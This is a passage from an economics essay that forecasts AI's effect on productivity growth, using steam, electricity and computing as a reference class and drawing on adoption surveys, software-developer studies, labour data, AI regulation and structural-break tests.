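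The formula could not produce explosive growth with inputs of this kind. Even if AI could profitably do every task and cut labour costs to zero, a labour share of 57 percent would limit the gain to 57 percent over ten years, or less than 6 points a year. Forecasts of 30 percent growth rely on something outside the formula, usually automated research.

### Revisions since 2024

The Stone Center's table, updated in November 2026, still has the 2024 inputs for both forecasts. Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel later repeated the 0.68 and its range unchanged in a newspaper article. Other economists' forecasts mostly fall between the two. *Miracle or Myth?* forecasts 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth a year. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, studied 65 American industries and forecast up to 0.9. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact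 of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* uses Acemoglu's approach but estimates that AI could affect 40 percent of labour income, almost twice his figure.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), by the economists Anton Korinek and Charles Jones and three co-authors, gives the widest range. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published it. The paper uses a similar formula to describe three scenarios up to 2030, which the Stone Center converts to 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 points of TFP growth a year. In the extreme scenario, AI affects tasks worth half the economy, firms use it for 60 percent of that work, and each use more than doubles productivity. GDP would be 32 percent higher by 2030. That pace would exceed the peak of any of the three historical technologies.

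### A forecast from three cases

The peak contributions of 0.38, 0.54 and 1.79 can also serve directly as a reference class. A contribution can't fall far below zero but has no obvious upper limit, so it makes sense to average the logarithms, which treats a doubling and a halving as steps of equal size. This gives a central estimate of 0.72 points a year, the cube root of 0.38 × 0.54 × 1.79.

The range around it is

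central estimate × or ÷ exp(*t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)).

Here *s*, the standard deviation of the logarithms, is 0.81, and *n* is the number of cases. The multiplier *t* comes from a standard statistical table and is larger when there are fewer cases. For an 80 percent interval with three cases, it is 1.89. The forecast is then 0.72 percentage points, with a range from 0.12 to 4.2. If American productivity would otherwise keep growing at its 2008–17 rate of 1.0 percent a year, the central forecast is growth of 1.7 percent a year, with an interval from 1.1 to 5.2 percent.

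A 95 percent interval based on the three cases runs from 0.01 to 41 points a year, so it includes both an effect too small to notice and explosive growth.

Dropping one case changes the result a great deal:

| Cases | Central estimate | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.72 | 0.12 to 4.2 |
| Without steam | 0.98 | 0.04 to 24 |
| Without electricity | 0.82 | 0.01 to 51 |
| Without computing | 0.45 | 0.18 to 1.2 |

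The central estimate more than doubles depending on whether the forecaster leaves out computing or steam. The interval without computing looks the most precise because steam and electricity have similar figures, but two cases are too few to show whether that similarity is a coincidence. The estimate also depends on how each case is measured. Using electricity's figure without spillovers lowers the three-case central estimate from 0.72 to 0.59.

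Even these wide ranges understate the uncertainty. Historians study steam, electricity and computing because they turned out to be important, so the comparison excludes technologies that disappointed. The forecast therefore applies only if AI proves similarly important.

It is no easier to predict when the gains will come. The geometric mean of the three waits of 80, 40 and 25 years is about 43 years, which would put AI's peak around 2065, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022. If the waits keep shrinking at the same rate, the next one would be about 14 years and the peak would come around 2036. Aghion and Bunel count from the 1990s, when machine learning gained prominence, and apply a thirty-year lag, so the gains should be arriving about now.

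## What happens to such a forecast if AI changes how institutions adapt?

Steam, electricity and computing each took a long time to have their largest measured effects, because engineers had to make the machines cheap and reliable and everyone else had to reorganise around them. If AI changes how quickly people reorganise, a forecast based on those delays will be wrong by an amount that depends on how much of each delay was spent reorganising. Historians have studied that share in most detail for the electric motor.

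### Rebuilding the factory around the motor

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how most American factories were powered in the 1880s. One steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a room or the entire factory.

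The first factory owners to buy electric motors mostly replaced the steam engine with them and kept the shafts and belts. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor. Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft.

The big gains came with unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories, because the walls no longer had to support heavy overhead machinery. They could also arrange machines in the order the materials needed them, and alter one department without shutting down the rest. David and Wright found that capital per unit of output fell in 15 of 17 major American industry groups during the 1920s, after rising in all 17 between 1899 and 1909. A reversal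 this broad suggests a common cause rather than a series of unrelated inventions.

The economic historian Paul David made this story famous in a 1990 article comparing the dynamo with the computer. His later paper, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), gives the dates. Thomas Edison opened the first central power stations in 1881. By the end of that decade, electric motors provided less than half of one percent of the mechanical power in American manufacturing. Their share was about 5 percent in 1899 and 11 percent in 1904, and it did not pass half until the 1920s. David points out that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only once it is more than halfway through its spread, so the large gains come well after the first enthusiasm.

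Owners waited to electrify largely because their old factories still worked. Suppose a steam-powered mill makes a length of cloth for $1.00 in wages, fuel and repairs. A new electric mill would make it for 80 cents, but the cost of building the mill adds another 30 cents. The owner is better off keeping the old mill until building gets cheaper, running costs rise or the old mill wears out.

Few people knew how to design the new factories, either. In *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, the journalist James Pethokoukis (2023) applies David's argument to AI. He quotes David's point that people had to work out the details for each kind of factory in each place, and that only this experience produced "a cadre of experienced factory architects and electrical engineers".

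### Schools, wages and power grids

Factory owners also depended on changes outside their control. David and Wright attribute the productivity surge of the 1920s to two largely independent developments, the spread of electric power and a change in the labour market. More than a million Europeans a year had moved to the United States in the decade before 1914. The First World War interrupted this migration, and Congress then restricted it. After 1920, industrial workers earned 50 to 70 percent more per hour, relative to prices, than they had ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about hiring and tried harder to keep their workers. Electrification gave them a further reason to do both, because an unreliable worker could disrupt a whole electrified plant.

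Employers found many of the workers they wanted in the high schools, which American states had expanded in the preceding decades. According to David and Wright, employers cared less about what graduates had learned than about the diploma as a sign that a person could follow instructions, adjust to a succession of routines and work reliably. In Britain, apprenticeships were in decline and no comparable schooling replaced them.

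British manufacturers could buy the same kind of motors, and real wages jumped in Britain too. But total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew only 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937, compared with more than 5 percent in America during the 1920s. Schooling cannot explain the whole gap, because British manufacturers had also lost export markets, and an overvalued pound made their goods more expensive abroad.

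How quickly American and British factories adopted the same electric motors depended heavily on what their governments did. American factories did not switch to electric power in large numbers until after 1914–17, when its real price fell substantially, partly because utilities built larger power stations and connected them over wider areas. Utilities could do this only after political changes moved their regulation from individual towns to state regulators. Britain relied on many small local suppliers until Parliament created the Central Electricity Board in 1926. Most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade British manufacturing was about as electrified as American manufacturing. British firms and officials could copy a system that Americans had spent decades working out.

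Nobody knows exactly how much of electricity's forty-year delay was institutional. As a rough indication, spillovers such as better factory layouts made up nearly half of Crafts's estimate of electricity's contribution to growth. Organisation clearly played a large part, though not every spillover came from it.

Past technologies also changed institutions. Electrification led to regional utilities under state regulation in America and a national grid in Britain, and it changed how large firms hired. A forecaster therefore cannot reject the adoption lags of past technologies just because AI will change institutions too.

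AI may be new in that it can do part of the adapting. Unlike an electric motor, which could not design the factory that would make good use of it, AI can draft a floor plan, rewrite a company's software, prepare training material for its staff and check a proposal against the regulations. The difference is one of degree, since computers already helped with some of this work through spreadsheets and design software. But they did little to speed up reorganisation, at least at first, which suggests that a firm can have such help and still not reorganise. David describes how firms in the 1980s gave personal computers to individual employees, often for tasks that were easy to change, and left the overall flow of work between departments much as it was.

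### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising costs money, and most of that spending does not appear in national statistics as investment. If a company pays its staff to learn a new system, statisticians count the wages as a cost but do not count the new skills and routines as output. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models how this omission affects productivity figures when a general-purpose technology arrives.

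A hypothetical firm has 100 employees and sells $10 million of services a year. For three years, it assigns 10 of them to redesign its work around a new technology. Sales fall to $9 million a year with the same number of staff, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent. But those 10 people are also producing a better way of working, and if that is worth what it costs the firm, true productivity has not fallen.

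In the fourth year all 100 employees go back to serving customers and sales reach $11.5 million. Measured productivity is now 15 percent above where it started, but this overstates the gain. At a normal return of 10 percent a year, the firm's $3 million investment in the redesign accounts for $0.3 million of the extra sales, so the true productivity gain is about 12 percent. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

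Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that including the hidden investment connected with computer hardware and software puts American total factor productivity 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017. David describes similar evidence from individual firms. Economists comparing companies first found that computers earned implausibly high returns, but most of the excess disappeared once they accounted for the training and reorganisation that computer-heavy companies had also paid for.

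Because of the J-curve, estimates of how long past technologies took to raise productivity depend partly on when the gains became visible in the statistics. If AI does much of the redesign cheaply, the dip in measured productivity should be shallower. But if firms do the same amount of redesign in less time, the dip should be deeper. To finish its 30 person-years of redesign in one year, the firm above would have to assign 30 of its 100 employees to it, and its measured productivity would fall by 30 percent that year. Disappointing productivity figures in AI's first years could therefore mean that firms are adapting slowly or that they are adapting very fast.

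### The Lucas critique

Economists have a general argument about why a relationship that held in the past can fail. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, criticised the large statistical models that governments used to compare policies. He wrote such a model as

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *θ*, *ε*ₜ).

Here *y* is the state of the economy, *x* the influences from outside the model, such as taxes or interest rates, and *ε* random shocks. Economists estimated the numbers in *θ*, such as how much households spend out of an extra dollar, from past data. To predict the effect of a new policy, they changed *x* and kept *θ* the same.

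Lucas objected that *θ* depends on the rules by which people make decisions. People choose those rules to suit the conditions they expect, so a lasting change in conditions will change both the rules and *θ*. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, implies that a relationship estimated under one set of conditions can fail under another.

Household spending was one of his examples. Suppose that families spend 90 percent of what they regard as their lasting income and ignore temporary ups and downs. An economist sees only their total income, and measures how much spending rises when it rises. The answer is

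measured response = 0.9 × *L* / (*L* + *T*),

where *L* is the variance of lasting income and *T* the variance of temporary income. If *L* is three times as large as *T*, the measured response is 0.9 × 3/4, or about 68 cents on the dollar. Now a government begins to send out frequent one-off rebates, and *T* becomes three times as large as *L*. The measured response falls to 0.9 × 1/4, or about 23 cents. The families have not changed their attitude to money, but anyone who relied on the old 68 cents would overestimate the effect of a rebate threefold.

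In this example, the rebates change the 68 cents but not the 90 percent, so only the 90 percent is invariant. Someone who had only the spending records could not know this until the rebates began.

A good short-term forecasting record does not show that a forecast will hold if AI changes how institutions adapt. Lucas noticed that the forecasters of his day kept their short-term forecasts accurate by re-estimating their equations and correcting them for recent errors. He argued that this accuracy was no evidence of how reliable the models would be under a different policy. Someone who updates a forecast of AI adoption every three months could likewise be right each time and still be badly wrong about 2040.

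Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, tested a modern version of the problem on simulated economies, where the true outcomes are known. Neural networks trained on ordinary conditions predicted them well, but their errors were up to about 40 times as large under extreme shocks. A change in government policy also led to large errors, but only if it took the economy into conditions missing from the training data. Simulating those conditions and adding them to the training data fixed much of the problem. A forecaster of AI's effects cannot collect the missing cases, because economic history has happened only once.

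The Lucas critique is a warning that a relationship may fail, not proof that it will. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, treat it as a hypothesis to test in each case. They note that an old relationship can survive if conditions change only slightly or if people keep making decisions as they did before. Lucas's followers preferred models that include people's expectations of the future, but when Estrella and Fuhrer tested several models against changes in American monetary policy, some of these were less stable than simple models that used only past values. Even a relationship that has survived every past change may fail under a new kind of change.

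### Is an adoption lag invariant?

The mill owner's rule was to rebuild when the full cost of a new mill fell below the running cost of the old one, and a factory owner today probably follows much the same rule. In the example, the new mill's full cost was $1.10 and the old mill's running cost was $1.00, so the owner waited. If better design tools cut the building cost from 30 cents to 15, the full cost would be 95 cents and the owner would rebuild at once. Like the 68 cents in the spending example, an adoption lag can change while the rule behind it stays the same, so a forecaster who treats the lag as a fixed property of technology makes the mistake that Lucas described.

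AI could change the lag by making reorganisation cheaper or more expensive, as in the mill example. This is not strictly the Lucas critique, because it changes the owner's options but not how he chooses among them. Lucas treated shifts caused by technological change as a separate reason for unstable estimates.

The second way is through people's expectations, which were Lucas's subject. Managers who know what happened with electricity may redesign their firms early and skip the stage when factories attached electric motors to their old shafts. But managers who expect next year's AI to be much better have a reason to wait, to avoid rebuilding their firms around a system that will soon be out of date. Expectations could therefore shorten or lengthen the lag.

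David was cautious about using the dynamo to predict the computer, although one comparison was very close. Small motors' share of American factory power grew by 26.2 percent a year from 1899 to 1914, and computers' share of the services of business equipment grew by 26.4 percent a year from 1979 to 1997. He warned that such matches are more likely to be coincidences than signs of the same underlying process. He and Wright argued that nobody can predict a technology's path from that of an earlier one, because the path depends on business decisions, government policies and expectations that do not exist yet.

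### Splitting a forty-year lag

A forecaster can still learn something from a historical lag by dividing it into parts and asking which ones AI might change. As an invented example, suppose a past technology took 40 years to come into full use, in three consecutive stages. Engineers took 10 years to make it reliable and cheap, firms took the next 20 to reorganise around it, and governments took the last 10 to write the necessary rules.

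| What AI does | Technical years | Organisational years | Regulatory years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 10 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Halves the organisational part | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Removes the organisational part | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Halves the organisational part, doubles the regulatory part | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Lengthens the organisational part by half | 10 | 30 | 10 | 50 |

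If firms reorganised twice as fast, the total delay would fall by only a quarter, from 40 years to 30. Even if they reorganised instantly, the technology would still need 20 years, because engineering and rule-making would take just as long. The reference class fails only to the extent that AI changes the parts that made up the delay. To bring the total below 20 years, AI would also have to speed up engineering or rule-making.

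In the fourth row, the old forecast of 40 years is correct only because two changes cancel out. Anyone who looked at the total alone would conclude that nothing had changed, and would not expect the lag to fall to 30 years if a government reformed its approval process.

Real stages also overlap. If governments had written their rules during the 20 years in which firms reorganised, the whole process would have taken 30 years. Halving the reorganisation time would cut the total to 20 years, but eliminating the remaining half would save nothing more, because the rules would still take 10 years.

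The history of electricity is hard to divide this neatly. David dates the main technical components of a universal supply system to about 1902, two decades after Edison's first stations. The real price of electric power fell by only 1.3 percent a year between 1892 and 1902, then by 6.8 percent a year over the next decade and 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920. About half of the forty years had passed before the technology was ready for general use. During the other half, power became cheaper, new utility laws were passed, factories aged and the labour market changed, all at the same time.

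Some of the difference between AI and electricity may have nothing to do with institutions. AI needs no new wires to reach most of its users, so it could spread faster than electricity even if firms and governments adapted no faster than they did in the 1920s.

### When AI makes a part longer

AI could slow institutional adaptation as well as speed it up, because a new technology can provoke rules and resistance. Britain's Electric Lighting Act of 1882 gave local authorities the right to buy out a private electricity supplier after 21 years. Investors were reluctant to pay for a power station they might have to sell on poor terms, and in 1888 Parliament extended the period to 42 years.

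AI could lengthen the regulatory part in a similar way. A hospital regulator that approves a scanner once may have to reassess diagnostic software every time the developer updates it. Professional bodies may insist that a licensed person check each decision, which would keep work at its old pace even where the software is faster. A serious accident could lead a government to halt a whole class of uses while it investigates.

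AI can also slow institutions down by making it easier to send them work. Suppose an agency receives 100 applications a year and can decide 100. Applicants then start writing their applications with AI, and the number doubles to 200 a year. The backlog grows by 100 a year, so after five years it holds 500 applications, and a new applicant waits five years for a decision. The same could happen to a planning office that receives twice as many objections or a court that receives twice as many lawsuits.

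The wait in this example has grown because the applicants have adapted quickly. If the agency used AI to decide cases twice as fast, no backlog would form. But an agency usually needs legal authority to change how it decides cases, and getting that authority is part of the regulatory delay.

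## Are firms, workers and states adapting faster than they did to earlier technologies?

Americans have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet, but they use it for only a small share of their working hours. Programmers, who have changed their work the most, write far more code than before but release only somewhat more software. Faster early adoption alone would not have sped up electrification much, because most of the delay came after factories could buy motors.

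### First use

*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) offers the closest comparison with older technologies. It reports a survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or code, and measures each technology's adoption from its first mass-market product, which for AI is ChatGPT in November 2022. The survey found that 54.6 percent used generative AI, ten points more than a year earlier. Three years after launch, the PC had reached 19.7 percent and the internet 30.1 percent, according to the technology vendor IEMLabs, which repeats the survey's figure for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that AI has spread faster in the United States than the PC or the internet did. In other countries, use ranges from over half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates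 to under a tenth in many poorer countries.

Generative AI's lead over the PC is much narrower at work than in overall use. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), which summarises the same economists' first survey, reports that 28 percent of employed Americans used generative AI for their jobs about two years after ChatGPT's launch, compared with 25 percent for the PC at a similar point. The published version of that research, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, also shows a smaller lead at work than in overall use.

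The comparison also favours AI because AI was much cheaper to try. An office PC in the early 1980s cost thousands of dollars, while a ChatGPT account was free to anyone who already had a computer. Some of AI's lead is therefore weak evidence that people have become better at adapting.

Official figures for firms are lower. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 3.7 percent said yes in September 2023 and about 10 percent did by late 2025. The question then covered only AI used to produce goods and services. In November 2025 the bureau broadened it to any business function, and the share rose to 17.3 percent. By early October 2026 it was 24.6 percent, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultant Kent Applied that tabulates the bureau's results.

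The wording then changed again because an executive order led the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead, according to the programmer Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The first two surveys with the new term gave 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the change doesn't seem to have confused many people. But the only long stretch with consistent wording is the eleven months before October 2026, when the share of firms using AI rose by about seven points.

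Other surveys give much higher numbers for the same country and almost the same month. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three of them. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, adds a version of the bureau's figure weighted toward firms with more employees.

| What the figure counts | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
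| Firms using AI, each firm counted once | 18% | December 2025 |
| Firms using AI, weighted by employees | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 41% | November 2025 |
| Share of the workforce at firms whose executives report using AI | 78% | November 2025 |

Allen thinks the surveys differ mainly in whom they sample. The firms that use AI most are those with 250 or more employees, which make up 0.9 percent of American firms but employ 56 percent of workers. Sampling can't explain the whole gap, because giving large firms their full weight raises the Census Bureau's figure only from 18 to 32 percent. Much of the remaining gap up to 78 percent probably comes from who answers and what they count as using AI. An executive who knows that a few staff use a chatbot can truthfully say that the firm uses AI, while a respondent to the Census Bureau may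 take the question to mean something more substantial.

FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. The figure comes from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, and excludes free tools and AI features inside other software. In Finland, 55 percent of enterprises used AI in spring 2026, up 17 percentage points from a year before, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

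Whichever figure is right, many firms began to use AI within four years of ChatGPT's release, but managers still affect the pace. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found large gaps in AI use between the United States and Europe. Differences in the kinds of workers and firms explain an important part of these gaps, and adoption is also closely linked to how firms manage staff and whether they encourage them to use AI.

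### How much people use it

The same American survey asks workers how many of their hours involve AI. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the results up to the second quarter of 2026:

| Measure | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employed adults who used AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which AI assisted | 4.1% | 6.3% |
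| Work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Spread over all workers, the last figure is about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week. Workers reported saving time equal to about 39 percent of their AI-assisted hours in 2024 and about 35 percent in 2026. So the total saving grew because people used AI for more hours, not because they reported saving more per hour, even though the tools had improved a great deal. These are workers' own estimates, and people may not notice or admit the time they save.

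If the share of assisted hours kept rising at this pace, it would reach a quarter of all work around 2041. It probably won't rise in a straight line, since technologies tend to spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The measure also misses some of the newest uses of AI. If a worker spends five minutes giving an AI agent a task and the agent works alone for six hours, the survey may record only the five minutes.

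AI use is broad but shallow. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). But less than 3 percent of job tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who perform them. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Someone used AI at 69 percent of the firms, but the executives used it for an average of an hour and a half a week.

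AI's quick start has not yet led to heavy use in most jobs. Comin and Mestieri likewise found that the earlier arrival of a technology did not close the gap between countries in how intensively people used it. The PC surveys have no comparable count of hours for the PC's first years, so we can't say whether AI use is deepening faster than PC use did.

### What happened when programmers could write code faster

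Programming is the main exception, and so the best place to look for reorganisation. Programmers submit changes to shared software as pull requests, which a colleague usually checks before the code joins the main version. AI can write the code in minutes, but everything from checking it to releasing a finished product involves other people, much as a motor in one corner of a factory still depended on everything around it.

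He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, its technology chief announced that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The company did not limit spending on the tools. It gave the researchers its records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

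It reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Output changed little when the order went out. It rose by about 12 percent when a developer first used an AI tool and grew further as the developer kept using it.

To estimate how much of this AI caused, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. This gives an increase of 1.46 times. The true effect is probably between 1.46 and 2.09, because the comparison removes any gains from better models and AI tools that reached both groups at once. Developers also chose when to start, so the keenest may have changed how they worked in other ways. Some of the researchers' alternative methods gave a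 noticeably smaller jump at adoption.

Most signs suggest that the developers did not simply game the target. The median pull request nearly doubled in length, which would not happen if people were splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The count does not measure whether the additional code was useful.

Old code may have limited the gains from AI, much as mills built for steam power limited the early gains from electricity. In software projects started since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44 percent. In older projects the rise was 12 percent, too small to distinguish from chance. The newer projects also use more modern programming languages and tools, so age may not be the cause of the difference.

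The company had to change how it checked code. It produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company mostly dealt with this by giving the checking to AI as well:

- The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent.
- The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 percent.
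- The share on which a human reviewer left a written comment fell from about 39 to about 21 percent.

Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes. That is reassuring but weak evidence, because faulty code can stay in a product for years before anyone traces a problem to it. Other programmers report similar pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8 percent said that the number of pull requests needing review had risen since AI-written ones became common. A public agency that receives a surge of AI-written applications faces the same backlog, but the software company could change its procedure without a new law.

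The second study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), covers many more people and follows the work further. Demirer, Musolff and Yang used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and records of when they adopted AI tools. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier. A comparison with people from the same week would have failed, because many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately.

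The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, a second kind of tool edits code alongside the developer, and the newest agents take a task and complete it alone. After a developer adopted all three, output rose by very different amounts at different stages:

| Stage of the work | Output, as a multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
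| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The 180 percent increase in commits therefore became a 30 percent increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues explain the loss with a model in which each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. Elasticity here measures how easily one input can replace the other, and zero would mean not at all. If both inputs start at 1, count equally and human effort stays fixed, the output of one stage is

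output = (½ × *code*⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3),

where the exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent. An unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26 percent, because people still have to do their part. The equal weights are an assumption to show the effect, but any weights give a ceiling of this kind. Better AI could raise the ceiling by doing more of the checking and releasing, as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied.

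New apps multiplied on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store from mid-2025, and more slowly on Google Play. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. The added apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, which could account for much of the benefit.

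Both studies end in the first half of 2026, before the latest models, and cover programming, the field where AI is most advanced, so neither gives a typical figure. For firms, the time from invention to first use has shortened a great deal. Reorganisation can also be quick where one company controls the whole process, buys unlimited tools and lets AI do some of the adapting. Rebuilding code review took ten months, far less than the decades that factories needed, but it meant changing one procedure rather than a whole building. Most firms have not yet reorganised much. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports an official survey in which 42 percent of small and medium-sized European firms used AI or software that helps to manage staff. Most of the users called their use limited and experimental.

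### Jobs and pay

Workers adapt by learning a tool, changing what they do in a job, and moving to other jobs when demand shifts. They have been quick to learn AI tools. On changes within jobs, *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) analyses answers from 26,104 European workers who use a computer. Those who used AI were 12.9 percentage points more likely than similar workers who did not to report losing some tasks, and 10.1 points more likely to report gaining new ones. These figures do not show whether AI use came before the changes in tasks, because people whose jobs were already changing may also have been more inclined to try AI.

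Few employers think AI has changed how many people they employ. In the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3 percent said it had raised their total employment, 2.0 percent said it had lowered it, and 95.7 percent said it had made no difference. Tabarrok points out that the answers were almost the same two years earlier. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. Over the next three years, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and lower employment by 0.7 percent, while employees expected employment at their firms to rise by 0.5 percent.

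The clearest sign of faster change is among people at the start of their careers. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Their first estimate, a year earlier, was 13 percent. They did not find widespread displacement among workers overall.

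Danish records show no comparable effect. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official data on their pay and hours. It found no effect on either two years after ChatGPT's launch, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out an average change of more than a couple of percent. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time.

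These findings can both be true. If an employer keeps its current staff on the same pay but hires fewer beginners, averages across all workers in an occupation would barely change. The Danish data also end before AI agents became common. However, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence in 2026 that AI had substantially cut hiring. Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else, such as a weak economy, was reducing it.

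Young workers may therefore be the first group for whom the labour market is adjusting quickly, but the evidence differs between countries and the cause is uncertain. Pay and total employment show no sign of adjusting sooner than they did to computers, which fits the Brookings finding that the mix of American occupations had changed only marginally faster after ChatGPT. We should expect this if firms have barely reorganised, and we can learn little from it about how fast workers could move if they had to.

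### Laws and public offices

Governments' first response to a new technology has sometimes been quick, though they are often said to lag behind. The English town of Godalming got a public electricity supply in 1881, and Parliament passed the Electric Lighting Act the next year. Parliament took longer to regulate railways. The Liverpool and Manchester line opened in 1830, and Parliament provided for government inspectors in 1840. It did not force companies to fit passenger trains with continuous brakes, which work on every carriage, until 1889, after a collision near Armagh had killed about 80 people.

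The European Union's AI Act falls between these cases. It entered into force in August 2024, 20 months after ChatGPT's launch. Duties for the developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine those developers in August 2026, 44 months after the launch. But the Commission had proposed the law in April 2021, before most people had heard of such models, and negotiators added the rules for them later. Counted from the proposal, the law took more than three years to pass. So the speed of the response depends on the starting date, as it did for steam, and on whether we count the first law or the first one that officials can enforce.

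By either measure, lawmakers have not clearly become faster. They took less time to regulate AI than railways but more than electricity, and two earlier cases are too few to establish a usual pace. An early law can also be a poor one, as the Electric Lighting Act was. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, because the technical standards firms needed for compliance were not ready.

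AI could still speed up the work of government itself. In the largest measurement, 20,000 British officials used Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, for three months in late 2024 and estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation by the Department for Business and Trade, with about 1,000 licences, found no evidence that the saved time had made its staff more productive. Today's tools can do much more, but both evaluations measured the time of individual officials, not the time that a permit, a benefit claim or a bill takes from start to finish. Faster desk work would shorten that time only if the case is waiting for an official to work on it, rather than for a notice period to end or a monthly committee to meet.

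## Can statistical tests show that the old pattern has ended?

Surveys can detect a change in one firm or occupation, but forecasting growth requires knowing whether the whole economy has left its old trend. Statistical tests can show this, though they need a decade or two of data to detect a change of ordinary size. American labour productivity has grown about one percentage point a year faster since 2023 than in the eighteen years before. The period since 2023 is too short to distinguish a structural break from a run of good years. Even a confirmed rise of this size would not show that AI has changed how institutions adapt, because electricity and computers also raised productivity growth.

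### Testing one date, or all of them

The economist Gregory Chow published the simplest test in 1960. The user picks a date, fits one model to the whole series and separate models to the years before and after that date, then checks whether the separate models fit so much better that chance is an unlikely explanation.

Suppose an economy grew by 1, 2, 0 and 1 percent in the four years before a technology arrived, and by 3, 2, 4 and 3 percent in the four years after. The average of all eight years is 2. The squared distances from it add up to 12. Measured from separate averages of 1 and 3, they add up to only 4. Chow's statistic compares that improvement with the scatter that remains:

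*F* = [(12 − 4) / 1] / [4 / (8 − 2)] = 12.

The 1 counts the extra average in the second model, and 8 − 2 is the number of years minus the number of averages in that model. If growth had not changed, *F* would exceed about 6 only one time in twenty, so an economist would conclude there was a break.

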